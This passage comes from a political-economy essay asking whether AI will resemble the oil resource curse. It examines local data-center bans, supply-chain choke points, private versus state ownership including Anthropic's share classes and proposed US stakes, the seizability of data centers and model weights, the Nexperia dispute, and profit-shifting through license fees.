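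Local opponents see permits as their main source of power. Local Progress's *No Buildout For Billionaires* (2026), a campaign guide for local officials, argues that technology companies depend on quick approval before a community has assessed the costs. That is plausible when companies are racing each other, since even a delay of a few months could be expensive.

But a vote may come too late to stop a data center. In Trenton, Ohio, about 80 percent of voters approved a ban on data centers that use more than 25 megawatts. The developer Prologis was already building a 250-megawatt one there. It sued the city nine days after the vote, arguing that it had valid permits and had already spent more than $42 million (Giella, 2026, *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US*). In Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, planning officials approved a data center despite new restrictions because the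 developers had applied under the old rules. Other developers have filed federal lawsuits against local pauses, according to Law360's *Developers Allege Data Center Bans Defy Due Process*.

Companies can also build a rejected data center somewhere else, such as the next county or a country whose citizens have no vote on it. The Council on Foreign Relations says American companies have increasingly looked for sites abroad. Residents can stop the whole industry only if enough places refuse, and even one willing government with cheap electricity could be enough to keep it going.

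State governments could override local bans, as some have done to get more housing built. Reason's *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026) considers this unlikely because data centers are so unpopular. But the federal government has its own land, and in 2025 it chose four Department of Energy sites for AI data centers.

The votes may reflect American democracy more than anything about AI. In 1995 Nigeria's military government hanged the writer Ken Saro-Wiwa and eight other Ogoni activists, who had protested against oil companies in the Niger Delta. The government depended on oil revenue, and its rulers didn't have to face voters. Ohio holds elections and gets most of its revenue from other taxes, so its officials can lose a data center without losing much revenue. If half the state's revenue came from data centers, they would have a much stronger reason to keep such questions off the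 ballot.

### A chain with a few irreplaceable links

A long supply chain doesn't necessarily spread power. If only one company can make a part, it can stop every company further along the chain. Akimitsu argues that competition authorities can do little about the most concentrated steps, because the companies are abroad or state-controlled. Governments fight over these steps with export controls and subsidies instead.

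Akimitsu adds that the danger is losing the part rather than paying more for it. Suppose a server costs $100,000 and contains $10 of gallium, a metal that comes almost entirely from China. If the price of gallium rose tenfold, the server would cost only $90 more, but if China stopped selling it, the manufacturer might be unable to make the server. A supplier can therefore have a lot of leverage even if it earns very little.

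Memory makers have both. Epoch AI reports that all three have effectively sold out of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and that major customers have offered to pay for new SK hynix production lines and even the ASML machines inside them. AI companies are in effect competing for supply. Nvidia's profits suggest that chip designers are in a strong position too.

I find this argument convincing that the leverage lies mostly with a few dozen companies and perhaps half a dozen governments, and that ordinary workers and residents have much less. Several holders are still better than one, because a president who wanted to live on AI income would have to stay on good terms with companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, whereas a sultan with an oil field needs only foreign customers and some engineers. But the companies and governments can make deals with one another without consulting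 the public, which weakens this check.

These choke points are also easier to move than oil. Akimitsu finds that minerals are most concentrated at the refinery and least concentrated in the ground, so other countries could build refineries. Moving the choke points could spread control among more countries, or let one powerful country bring the whole chain under its government. The United States has used incentives to attract TSMC, which has committed $165 billion to as many as six factories in Arizona. Even so, the Council on Foreign Relations expects the American share of leading chip manufacturing to reach only about 28 percent by 2032.

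### If machines build the machines

Chip factories are already highly automated. Robots carry silicon wafers between machines, and people mostly maintain the equipment and work out why a batch has failed. AI could take over much of the diagnosis first, leaving repairs to technicians. Building sites are harder to automate because every site is different, so electricians may keep their leverage longer than engineers do.

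If robots eventually did both jobs, workers would lose the power to stop production. Residents would still have their votes and property rights, since neither depends on their labor. But a government that no longer needed their work or taxes would lose little by overriding those votes and rights, and a local ban depends on courts and officials to enforce it.

Foreign suppliers might lose their leverage too. ASML is hard to copy because its machines rely on practical knowledge that its engineers and a large network of suppliers have built up over decades. If AI could rediscover this knowledge and run the factories, the United States or China might be able to produce everything at home. One state could then control AI production much as an oil ruler controls a field, with little restraint from foreign suppliers. That state would still need suitable minerals and several years of construction,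 and nobody has yet shown that AI can replace the practical experience.

### Evidence that would settle the question

The best evidence of residents' power would come from tracking the projects that voters have blocked. If most of them restart in nearby counties within a year or two, at about the same cost, residents can choose where data centers go but not whether companies build them. If total construction slows, or developers start paying towns much more for permission, the votes have given residents bargaining power. The Trenton lawsuit will help show whether a vote can stop a project that already has its permits.

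To test whether workers have power over the supply chain, researchers could study a long strike at TSMC or one of the memory makers. If the strike cut the supply of AI chips within weeks, it would show that the staff can disrupt the industry. Whether the strikers won anything for people outside the company would matter even more.

National accounts could show whether AI is becoming an enclave. Statisticians would need to calculate how much of each dollar of AI revenue goes to wages and suppliers within the country, excluding construction, which may be temporary. If that share kept falling while AI's share of the economy rose, AI would be becoming more like Angola's oil industry, however many countries helped to make the chips.

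## Does private ownership of AI change its political effect?

A ruler who owns an oil field can sell the oil and keep the money, but a government that wants money from a private AI company has to tax it, and the owners can resist. Some political scientists think state ownership of the oil, rather than the oil itself, causes the harm in oil states. If they are right, privately owned AI might do much less harm.

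### Oil under different owners

The usual remedies for the resource curse, such as savings funds and transparency rules, often fail because they depend on strong institutions that many oil states lack. *Combating the Resource Curse* (Weinthal and Jones Luong, 2006) argued that some countries would do better to let their own citizens own the industry privately. A government that owns an oil company can take the company's money without a clear tax law. Private owners want to know what they will owe next year, and the government wants to know what it will receive. Since neither side trusts the other, both can gain from written rules and a competent tax office.

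Jones Luong and Weinthal, in *Oil is Not a Curse* (2010), tested this idea on five oil-rich former Soviet countries. All five inherited similar institutions but chose different forms of ownership after 1991. Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan kept their industries under state control. Azerbaijan kept ownership but let foreign companies run much of the production, Kazakhstan sold heavily to foreigners, and Russia sold most of its oil companies to Russian businessmen. The book's last chapter, *The Myth of the Resource Curse*, concludes that these choices help explain why the countries' tax and spending systems diverged. Russia is the main success in this account, because its government and oil companies negotiated a simpler tax code after the financial crisis of 1998.

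Five countries is a small sample, and Russia is a doubtful example of private ownership. The political scientist Miriam Lowi asked whether its oil was really in private hands, and Jones Luong and Weinthal took up her question in their *Response to Miriam R. Lowi's review of Oil Is Not a Curse* (2013). Russian authorities arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, who ran the oil company Yukos, in 2003, and by the end of 2004 state-owned Rosneft had acquired Yukos's main production unit.

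A good tax system doesn't make a government accountable, which is a bigger problem for the comparison with AI. As *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* points out, commodity prices surged after 1998 while Vladimir Putin was centralizing power and the Kremlin was regaining control of national television. Russians were losing political power in the same years that their tax system improved.

Andersen and Ross trace oil's political harm to the nationalizations of the 1970s. They reused Haber and Menaldo's data on 163 countries from 1800 to 2006 but allowed the effect of oil to change around 1980. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers became democratic at almost the same rate as other countries. After 1980, the other countries did so at more than twice the oil producers' rate. Andersen and Ross cite an estimate that governments received half of the profits on their oil in the early 1960s and, after expropriating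 the companies, 98 percent by 1974.

But oil prices also soared in the 1970s. Suppose the profit on a barrel rose from $2 to $10. A government that took half would get $5 instead of $1, and nationalization would raise that to $9.80, so the higher price would add about as much revenue as nationalization. Andersen and Ross had no reliable data on when each country gained control of its oil, and they say they can't prove that the new revenue caused the change.

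Rulers also choose whether to nationalize oil. If those who most want to escape accountability are the most likely to nationalize, then nationalization is partly a result of bad government. *Book review roundtable nationalizing natural resources*, which discusses Paasha Mahdavi's book on these decisions, includes the objection that the book should give more weight to foreign pressure.

American states are a useful test because private companies and landowners have produced most of their oil from the start. In *Lessons from Strange Cases*, Goldberg, Wibbels and Mvukiyehe (2008) used 73 years of data on the states and studied Texas and Louisiana in detail. They found that states that depended more on natural resources had slower economic growth and less competitive politics. This suggests that government ownership doesn't explain all of the harm from oil.

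The study's weakness is that Texas and Louisiana are both in the South, where the Democratic Party faced little opposition for decades, largely because Southern states had stopped most Black citizens from voting. Results for American states also depend on the period, the resource and whether researchers treat the South separately. Even a state with lopsided elections remained subject to federal courts, and its residents could move elsewhere.

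The evidence that state ownership is to blame is therefore mixed. Ownership clearly affects how much money reaches the government, but private ownership of oil companies didn't prevent democracy from failing in Russia. Norway has remained a democracy even though the state owns two thirds of Equinor, the country's largest oil company.

### Representation for the people who pay

A government that depends on taxing private companies has to listen to their owners, but this may not help anyone else. English kings needed Parliament's consent to new taxes long before most people could vote. Until 1832, fewer than one adult in ten could vote, mainly because the law required voters to own property. If a few AI companies supplied most of a government's revenue, their owners would be in a similar position to those voters.

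Citizens would get some benefits from this, because courts that stop a government from seizing a data center may also stop it from seizing a house. But an AI company that employs few people has little reason to ask for better schools, and it may well ask for lower taxes or weaker safety rules.

In Louisiana, an oil company used such bargaining to get a tax refund from a nearly autocratic politician. In December 1934 the state imposed a tax of five cents on each barrel of refined oil. Standard Oil, which had a large refinery in Baton Rouge, began laying off workers. Huey Long, the senator who dominated the state's government, soon agreed to give back four of the five cents.

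Owners also have more reason than voters to pay attention to tax law. If a tax increase would cost an AI company $5 billion a year, the company could spend $1 billion a year fighting it and still save $4 billion a year if it won. Divided among 150 million taxpayers, the same $5 billion is about $33 each, which gives each of them little reason to write to Congress.

James and Rivera (2019), in *Rent Protection and Political Corruption*, model an oil company that pays politicians, legally or illegally, to lower the tax on extraction. As the oil becomes more valuable, a tax cut is worth more to the company, so it pays more for one. If AI owners behave in the same way, the government will find AI hardest to tax when AI earns the most.

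In 2006, while Alaska's legislature was debating a new oil tax, the head of the oil-services company VECO was bribing legislators to keep it low. He pleaded guilty in 2007, and later that year the legislature raised the tax. Prosecutors and voters were still able to correct the problem, but that might be harder in an economy where most people had no taxable income.

How far owners capture a government probably depends on how corrupt its politics already were. *Deep Determinants of Corruption?* uses federal corruption convictions in the fifty American states between 1976 and 2012 to argue that resource windfalls increase corruption only where it is already high. Convictions are an imperfect measure because they depend partly on how hard prosecutors look and exclude legal influence, such as campaign spending.

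AI companies already spend heavily on politics, but they don't all want the same thing. Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has raised more than $100 million and opposes strict state regulation of AI. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. This rivalry makes it less likely that the industry as a whole will capture government. It would help less on taxes, which all the companies have a reason to keep low.

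### Who controls Anthropic

Private ownership can leave a few people, rather than many investors, in control of a very large company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, describes who will control the company once it sells shares to the public.

| Share class | Who holds it | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | 49.9% on most matters, divided among all Class A shares |
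| F | A company that the seven co-founders own; one share | 50.1% on most matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust; one share | Elects a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them |

The extra votes held by Anthropic's founders don't depend on how much of the company they own. The seven founders each hold about 240 million Class A shares, together roughly a tenth of the company, based on figures in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Each has pledged to give away 80 percent, after which they would together own about 2 percent of the company and still control most of the votes.

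The founders' power has some limits. If most of the founders can't agree, their share votes in the same proportions as the public's shares, and it disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The trust chooses most of the directors, and its trustees have no financial stake in the company. But the trustees choose their own successors, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). Mowshowitz also reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

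A government bargaining with Anthropic would therefore deal with perhaps a dozen people. This could make a deal over taxes easier, because founders who have given away most of their shares would lose little from a tax on profits. Having so few people involved would also make a private deal easier. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must weigh the interests of people its conduct affects, but those people have no vote. The other leading developers are structured differently, so Anthropic's arrangement is evidence about only one company.

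### What the American government owns

The American government has started to take direct ownership in the chip industry. In August 2025 it agreed to take about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel, paying mostly with subsidies the company was already due to receive. The government got no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters.

In the same month, Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the American government 15 percent of their revenue from certain AI chips sold in China in return for export licenses. The arrangement was legally questionable because the American constitution forbids taxes on exports. In December President Trump announced that the government would take 25 percent of sales to China of a more powerful Nvidia chip, the H200. In January 2026 the government imposed a 25 percent tariff on such chips when they enter the United States on their way to other countries.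 If Nvidia sold $10 billion of them to China in a year, the government would collect $2.5 billion. That is far too little to fund the federal government, whose annual revenue is more than $5 trillion.

Public stakes in AI developers would be much larger. In June 2026 Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026). OpenAI would donate shares to a "Public Wealth Fund", while Anthropic was not taking part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was suggesting a 5 percent stake from each leading company, according to Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill to take 50 percent, which would create a fund worth $7 trillion.

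These were still proposals when Cameron (2026) reviewed them in *Silicon Valley Socialism* on October 7. Later that month, Anthropic's filing set out five classes of shares, none reserved for the government.

The government already has a claim on AI profits through the 21 percent federal corporate tax. If companies paid the full rate and distributed the rest, public stakes would change the government's share as follows.

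| Arrangement | Government's share of profits |
|---|---|
| Corporate tax only | 21% |
| Corporate tax and a 5 percent stake | 25% |
| Corporate tax and a 50 percent stake | 60.5% |
| Oil exporters, early 1960s | 50% |
| Oil exporters, 1974 | 98% |

Altman's proposal would make little difference. Sanders's would give the federal government a larger share of AI profits than oil exporters received before they nationalized their oil industries. Even so, if the $7 trillion fund paid out 4 percent a year, it would provide $280 billion, or about 5 percent of federal revenue, while Saudi Arabia gets well over half of its revenue from oil. A fund of this size would become politically dangerous only if AI profits grew enormously or taxes on wages collapsed.

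A government stake could affect regulation much sooner. Kimball (*Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, 2026) warns that a government with half the shares would have a reason never to let the companies fail. If a new safety law reduced their value by a tenth, the fund would lose $700 billion. With Altman's 5 percent, the loss would be $70 billion, still enough to make a finance minister hesitate. Zuckerman (*Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, 2026) suspects that AI companies may be offering stakes partly as insurance against regulation.

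Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, think critics overlook the civic benefits of public stakes. Those benefits depend largely on who controls the money. Alaska invests part of its oil income in a fund and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982, which gives them a reason to watch how politicians manage the fund. But in 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. Citizens would be in a stronger position if they had a legal right to the income instead of having to hope for a payment each year.

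### State control without state ownership in China

In China, the government can control a company while owning almost none of it. ByteDance, which developed TikTok, is also a leading AI company. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1 percent of its main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. DeepSeek grew out of a private hedge fund, while Zhipu, another model developer, raised money from investment funds belonging to several Chinese cities. All three companies have to obey the Communist Party, regardless of who owns their shares.

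Jones Luong and Weinthal criticize earlier scholars for treating ownership and control as the same thing. The distinction matters because private owners restrain a government only if they can refuse its demands. In 2020, for example, Chinese regulators halted the stock-market debut of the payments company Ant Group days after its founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticized them. An AI company in that position may keep its profits, but it can't bargain over how the government uses its power.

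The Chinese state still doesn't receive AI profits as automatically as Kuwait receives oil money, because it has to tax them. Much of its support for AI has also involved spending money. So although the state needs little permission from its AI companies, it doesn't depend on them for its income.

### A merger with the security agencies

Carvalho explores a tail-risk scenario in which security concerns turn the leading AI companies into partnerships with the security agencies, blurring the distinction between private and state ownership. Such a partnership could punish a company or a whole country by cutting off its access to AI.

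Jones Luong and Weinthal see clear rules as the main benefit of private ownership. Owners and officials write these rules because each side fears the other. If they shared the same interests, they would have less need for such rules, and private ownership would lose this benefit. The public would also find it harder to learn what the two sides had agreed, since much of it would be secret.

A merger between AI companies and the government would have partial precedent. Carvalho notes that Ford's factories switched from cars to bombers during the Second World War. But Ford went back to selling cars, and companies such as Lockheed Martin have depended on military contracts for decades without taking over the rest of the economy. A merger would probably last only if AI companies needed the government's money or protection more than they needed their other customers. Anthropic, for example, currently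 gets most of its revenue from businesses.

Relations between Anthropic and the government in 2026 have also been too hostile to look like a merger. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and on August 27 a federal court in California ruled that this was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). Anthropic had sued the government and won, which an arm of the security state could hardly do. A month later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and other AI executives met Trump at the White House. Even so, *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) highlights the administration as a risk in Anthropic's October filing.

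Carvalho's scenario is therefore plausible in a war or a severe international crisis, but it doesn't resemble the present. It would become more plausible if security agencies gained a veto over which customers could use the best models, or if courts stopped ruling against the government in such disputes.

### Comparing companies with and without state owners

If Washington takes shares in some AI companies but not others, researchers could compare how officials treat the two groups. If companies without a government stake repeatedly paid fines for breaking safety rules, while companies with one broke the same rules and paid nothing, that would show that ownership was weakening regulation. The evidence would be stronger if the government had chosen its stakes by a fixed rule, since otherwise it might have bought into companies it already favored.

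Researchers could also get better evidence from oil by identifying the year each government gained control of its oil, then comparing countries that nationalized with those that didn't when prices were the same. If democracy fared equally badly in both groups, the size of the revenue would matter more than who owned the wells.

Researchers could detect capture of government by private owners by tracking proposed laws that most voters support and the leading AI companies oppose. Companies will win some of these disputes in any democracy. If they won more often as their share of tax revenue grew, even where their campaign spending stayed the same, the most likely reason would be the government's dependence on their taxes.

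## Can data centers and model weights be seized?

Private owners can bargain with a government only if it can't take what they own. Oil companies lost that bargaining power when governments nationalized their fields in the 1970s. Private ownership would do little to restrain a ruler who could take AI assets as easily. But if taking them destroyed most of their value, a ruler would find it much harder to rely on AI for revenue than on oil.

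### Oil fields, river diamonds and coffee

A government or an army can hold the few places where a point-source resource, such as oil, is concentrated, but no one can hold all the places that produce a diffuse resource, such as rice from small farms.

In *The Varieties of Resource Experience* (2005), Isham, Woolcock and colleagues tested whether this difference affects how well governments work. They measured how heavily developing countries relied in 1980 on four kinds of export: manufactures, diffuse resources, point-source resources (including plantation crops such as sugar), and coffee and cocoa. They then compared these figures with six ratings of each country's institutions in the 1990s, including the rule of law and the absence of corruption, after allowing for income, schooling, region and other factors.

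Countries that relied more on point-source exports had worse ratings on all six measures, while reliance on diffuse exports made no clear difference. A difference in point-source reliance about as large as that between Angola and Cameroon lowered the rule-of-law rating by 0.39 points, a large effect of more than half a standard deviation. But before adjusting for other factors, point-source and diffuse exporters had the same average rule-of-law rating, –0.40. The result therefore depends on whether the researchers adjusted for the right factors, in a sample of only 62 to 66 countries.

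Coffee and cocoa exporters also did worse, on four of the six measures, even though small farmers grow much of the crop. Isham and colleagues point out that the trees grow slowly and can't be moved, so a government can take much of the farmers' income through a marketing board, a state agency that buys the crop. The government can do this without holding every farm because it controls a step that every farmer depends on.

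Concentration matters to rebels as well as rulers. *The Political Ecology of War* (Le Billon 2001) studies how armed groups lived off natural resources once their Cold War sponsors stopped paying. *Diamonds, Blood, and Taxes* (Snyder and Bhavnani 2005) uses a related distinction between lootable and nonlootable resources. *Does Lootable Wealth Breed Disorder?* (Snyder 2004) defines lootable wealth as valuable goods that people need little money or equipment to produce. For example, anyone with a pick, a shovel and a sieve can dig diamonds out of a riverbed, and the stones are small enough for a smuggler to swallow.

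The political theorist Wiens (2013) treats the distinction between point-source and diffuse resources as roughly equivalent to the one between nonlootable and lootable resources, with oil as point-source and nonlootable, and river diamonds as diffuse and lootable. Coffee fits less well because it is diffuse but harder to loot. According to Le Billon's later chapter *The Geography of “Resource Wars”*, it sold for only about $1.50 a kilogram in the 1990s, so rebels needed trucks and roads to profit from it. River gems sold for up to $500,000 a kilogram.

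During Angola's civil war, the government funded itself with offshore oil, which rebels couldn't reach and foreign companies would buy only from the recognized government. The rebel movement UNITA earned up to $3 billion in the 1990s from diamonds, which were spread over too wide an area for the government to control and could be sold to any smuggler.

But lootable wealth doesn't always lead to war. Lujala, Gleditsch and Gilmore (2005), in *A Diamond Curse?*, found a strong link between river diamonds and the start of civil wars, but mixed results once they accounted for other causes. Snyder notes that Siaka Stevens ruled Sierra Leone for 17 years with the same diamonds that later paid for a rebellion.

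### What someone who took AI assets would get

| Asset | Concentrated? | Easy to carry off? | Skill needed to use it | Value after capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil field | Yes | No | High, but foreign crews can supply it | Decades of output |
| River diamonds | No | Yes | Very little | Nearly the full price |
| Coffee | No | Only with trucks | Many willing farmers | A harvest a year while farmers keep working |
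| Data center | Yes | No | High, plus power, software and spare parts | Falls over several years |
| Loose AI chips | No | Yes | Little to resell, a lot to use | Falls over several years |
| Model weights | No, once someone copies them | Yes | High, plus many chips | Commercial value can fall within months |

Soldiers could surround a data center within hours, but keeping it running would be harder. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia chips in 2024, it reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Faulty chips caused many of them. Without engineers and spare parts, a captured site's output would fall.

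A seized data center's income might shrink sooner, because customers could send their work elsewhere. But the captor could still use the chips to run an open-weight model, only months behind the best, for surveillance or office work. The data center would therefore be more useful to a ruler who wanted control than to one who wanted money.

Chips are more lootable once they are removed from the data center. An Nvidia H100 card, a leading AI chip in 2023, weighed a little over a kilogram and sold for about $25,000, within the price range of river gems. In December 2025, American prosecutors announced that a smuggling network had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. Unlike diamonds, stolen chips face competition from better models every year.

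### Stolen model weights

A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, takes up about a terabyte if each number needs one byte, so it fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. Running one copy would take at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and serving millions of customers would take whole data centers.

Theft also leaves the owner with a working model, whereas an oil company that loses a field loses every barrel the new holder pumps. The company in the earlier example sells 100 million units of AI work a month at $5 each, with running costs of $1 a unit. Suppose a thief copies its model, has enough chips to sell 5 million units a month, and has four months before an equally capable open-weight model appears. Even if the thief could charge the full $5, it would earn only $80 million above running costs. The owner would earn $1.52 billion above running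 costs in those four months, even if it lost 5 million sales a month to the thief.

If the thief published the weights instead, anyone with chips could offer the same service, and the price would fall toward $1. The owner would lose most of that income and the thief would gain none of it, so theft destroys AI profits more easily than it transfers them.

Something close to this happened in 2023, when Meta shared the weights of its first LLaMA model with approved researchers and somebody posted them online about a week later. By July, Meta was giving away a better model, Llama 2.

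Stolen weights may stay useful to a government after they lose their commercial value, because a model can still read intercepted messages or process tax returns long after better ones come out. But a government can already download an open-weight model for these tasks, and theft would usually put it only months ahead. It would gain much more by stealing a model that the developer had never released.

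A government may be able to control a model even if it can't prevent copying. Sánchez de la Sierra (2018), in *On the Origins of the State*, studied armed groups in eastern Congo. When demand rose for coltan, a bulky ore that miners can't hide, the groups settled at the mines and taxed it there. Gold is easy to hide, so when demand for it rose, they settled in the villages where people spent the income from it and collected taxes there. A government that had lost track of a model's weights could likewise watch the large data centers needed to run the model for many customers.

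### What the Dutch government gained from controlling Nexperia

The Dutch government's intervention at the chipmaker Nexperia tested whether a state that takes control of a company also gets its output. Nexperia, which the Chinese company Wingtech owns, makes simple chips that carmakers use in large numbers. In September 2025 the government restricted Wingtech's control on national security grounds. It also barred Nexperia for a year from changing its assets, intellectual property, business or staff. An Amsterdam court then suspended Nexperia's chief executive, who had founded Wingtech.

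But the Dutch authorities controlled only part of production. Nexperia's factories in Germany and Britain make wafers, the silicon discs that hold the circuits, and plants in Asia turn them into finished chips. About 70 percent of shipments came from one plant in Dongguan, China, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). In October 2025 China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, and the Dutch headquarters stopped sending them wafers. Carmakers ran short of chips, and Honda cut production in North America.

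China soon eased its export ban, and the Dutch government suspended its order in November 2025. But the court's measures remained in place, and Nexperia was still split in September 2026. Its Chinese plants couldn't get wafers from its European factories, and its headquarters couldn't use the Chinese plants.

Each side has tried to manage without the other. Yicai Global reports that the Chinese arm says it found local wafer suppliers and began early production with their wafers in July and August 2026. Its head expected the three main product lines to have an all-Chinese supply chain by the end of the year. People in the industry suspect that competitors have taken some of the Chinese arm's customers.

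In July, China's commerce ministry said the Chinese and Dutch governments had agreed to encourage the companies in the dispute to negotiate (Wang, *China, Netherlands urge Nexperia talks as Wingtech warns of 1H loss*, 2026). By early September, a court in Dongguan had frozen about $300 million of assets belonging to Nexperia and others (Yicai Global, *Wingtech Secures Freeze on Dutch Chipmaker Nexperia’s China Assets Amid Control Battle*, 2026). Nexperia said the freeze didn't affect its daily operations (Tom's Hardware, *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets*).

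On November 11 the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its claims in China or face penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech says it will appeal and that the ruling has no force in China, according to *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state media outlet. The court-appointed officials overseeing Nexperia plan to find out whether investors would buy a stake, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Wingtech says they have also proposed separating the Chinese operations, but the officials deny planning to divide the company. Wingtech's shares have lost more than 70 percent of their value this year, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026).

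Legal control of Nexperia didn't bring control of its output. But the Dutch government wanted to keep chipmaking in Europe rather than collect Nexperia's profits, and it may have succeeded. The case is also closer to seizing a chip factory than a data center. A data center's foreign suppliers could refuse to send new parts, but the chips already installed would keep working for a while.

### Bargaining over equipment that wears out

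In 1971 the economist Raymond Vernon described how a host country gains power over a foreign company after the company invests there. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) explains this theory, known as the obsolescing bargain. Before a company builds a mine, it can still go elsewhere, so the government offers it good terms. Once the company has built the mine, it can't move it, and local people may learn to run it. The government can then raise taxes or seize the mine.

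The oil nationalizations of the 1970s fit this pattern well, but some companies in that period protected themselves. In 1971, Chile nationalized the copper mines of Kennecott and Anaconda, two American companies. Kennecott, which had built alliances in Chile and abroad, got nearly full compensation, while Anaconda, which had no allies in Chile, got none.

The theory works less well for manufacturing. Kobrin (1987), in *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, studied 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 countries and found no general shift of power toward the host government. Where technology keeps changing, the shift is very slow, and the company may gain power. Eden and colleagues explain that a company can keep its leverage by supplying new technology that the host needs.

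AI chips make a data center more like these factories than like a mine. Suppose a company spends $6 billion on chips that last five years and $4 billion on a building and power connection that last 20. If each loses value at a steady rate over its lifetime, a government that seized the site after one year would get assets worth $8.6 billion. After five years it would get only the building and power connection, worth $3 billion. A ruler who waited five years to seize a large Middle Eastern oil field would lose very little.

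A host government has the most leverage just after new chips arrive. As the chips age, the government has less of value to seize, and the company regains leverage because it can refuse to replace them. Short-lived chips force the two sides to renegotiate every few years, but they don't fully reverse the obsolescing bargain.

The host government would keep more bargaining power if electricity were scarce, because the company might have nowhere better to put its next chips. The government could then demand more each time the company installed new ones. A chip shortage would also help the government, because old chips would hold their value longer than in the example.

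### Governments, rebels and thieves

Unlike rebels or thieves, a host government that seizes a data center can order staff to keep working, guarantee the power supply and make the seizure legal under its own laws. In April 1952 President Truman seized most of America's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the companies' managers kept running them on the government's behalf. The Supreme Court ruled the seizure unconstitutional in June, and Truman returned the mills.

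Rebels could probably use data centers only for extortion. Le Billon rates onshore oil as hard for rebels to produce but easy to use for extortion, because they can threaten the pipelines. Data centers depend on power lines much as oil depends on pipelines, and Iranian attacks on Gulf sites in 2026 showed that an enemy can damage a data center without being able to run it.

A government can also threaten data centers without using force, by cutting off their electricity. Snyder argues that rulers who can't produce a resource themselves can still get a share of the income by threatening to stop all production. The threat is believable only if the ruler can manage without that income, so a government that already depended on AI revenue would find it harder to use.

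Seizure would be easiest in the countries that lead in AI. The American or Chinese government could take the weights, data centers and offices together, while a Gulf state could take only the buildings and chips on its territory. The American government would still face courts, as Truman did when he seized the steel mills in 1952, and both governments would need engineers willing to stay, at least until AI could do their work. These obstacles help most citizens only if they keep the government dependent on ordinary taxes.

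### Cases that would settle the question

The best test would be a case where a host government seized a working data center. Researchers would need to know how much computing the site sold before the seizure, six months after it, and three years after it. If sales stayed steady for three years, the government must have found replacement parts and customers, and a data center would be more like an oil field than it now appears. If sales collapsed but the government kept using the chips itself, the seizure would have brought it power but little income.

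Tax changes could provide evidence sooner. If host governments tend to raise taxes on data centers just after companies install new chips, and offer better terms as the chips age, the bargain starts again with each new set of chips. If taxes rise steadily regardless of the chips' age, the sites and power connections must matter more than the chips.

Researchers could compare a developer's prices and sales before and after its model weights leak with those of rivals over the same period. They would need to separate private leaks from public ones, since only weights that everyone can download should lower prices quickly. At Nexperia, the number of chips each half of the company shipped in 2025, 2026 and 2027 would show how much the split reduced output and how long each half took to replace what the other had supplied.

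## Can governments tax AI profits?

A government that would gain little by seizing a data center could still tax the company that owns it. Oil states have found it easy to tax oil companies, because a company can't move an oil field. Norway taxes oil profits at 78 percent, with 22 points from its ordinary company tax and 56 from a special oil tax. The state also owns stakes in many fields, so its total share of the profits is larger.

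Companies keep producing in Norway because the special tax falls mainly on rent. They can deduct their investment immediately, and the state gives them cash back if they make a loss. Norway would take about $39 of the $50 rent on the $70 barrel in the earlier example. The company would still keep $11 more than it needs to make production worthwhile.

AI profits are much easier to move than oil profits. A developer's customers, computers and engineers may be in three countries, while the profits go to whichever part of the company owns the software and patents. As Wossnig (2026) points out in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, a British customer of OpenAI signs a contract with the company's Irish subsidiary or American parent.

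### A license fee of 90

Suppose an AI company's subsidiary has sales of 200 and makes a profit of 100 before paying to use the company's model. The country where it operates taxes profits at 25 percent. An affiliate in a country with a 5 percent tax owns the model and charges the subsidiary a license fee of 90. The subsidiary deducts the fee, so its taxable profit falls to 10.

| | Tax where the customers are | Tax where the affiliate is | Total |
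|---|---|---|---|
| No license fee | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| License fee of 90 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 7 |
| License fee of 90, with a 15 percent minimum tax there | 2.5 | 13.5 | 16 |

The company saves 18 without moving any customers or engineers. Tax rules require affiliates to charge each other what unrelated companies would pay. But developers seldom license their best models to unrelated companies on similar terms, so tax officials have little to compare the fee with.

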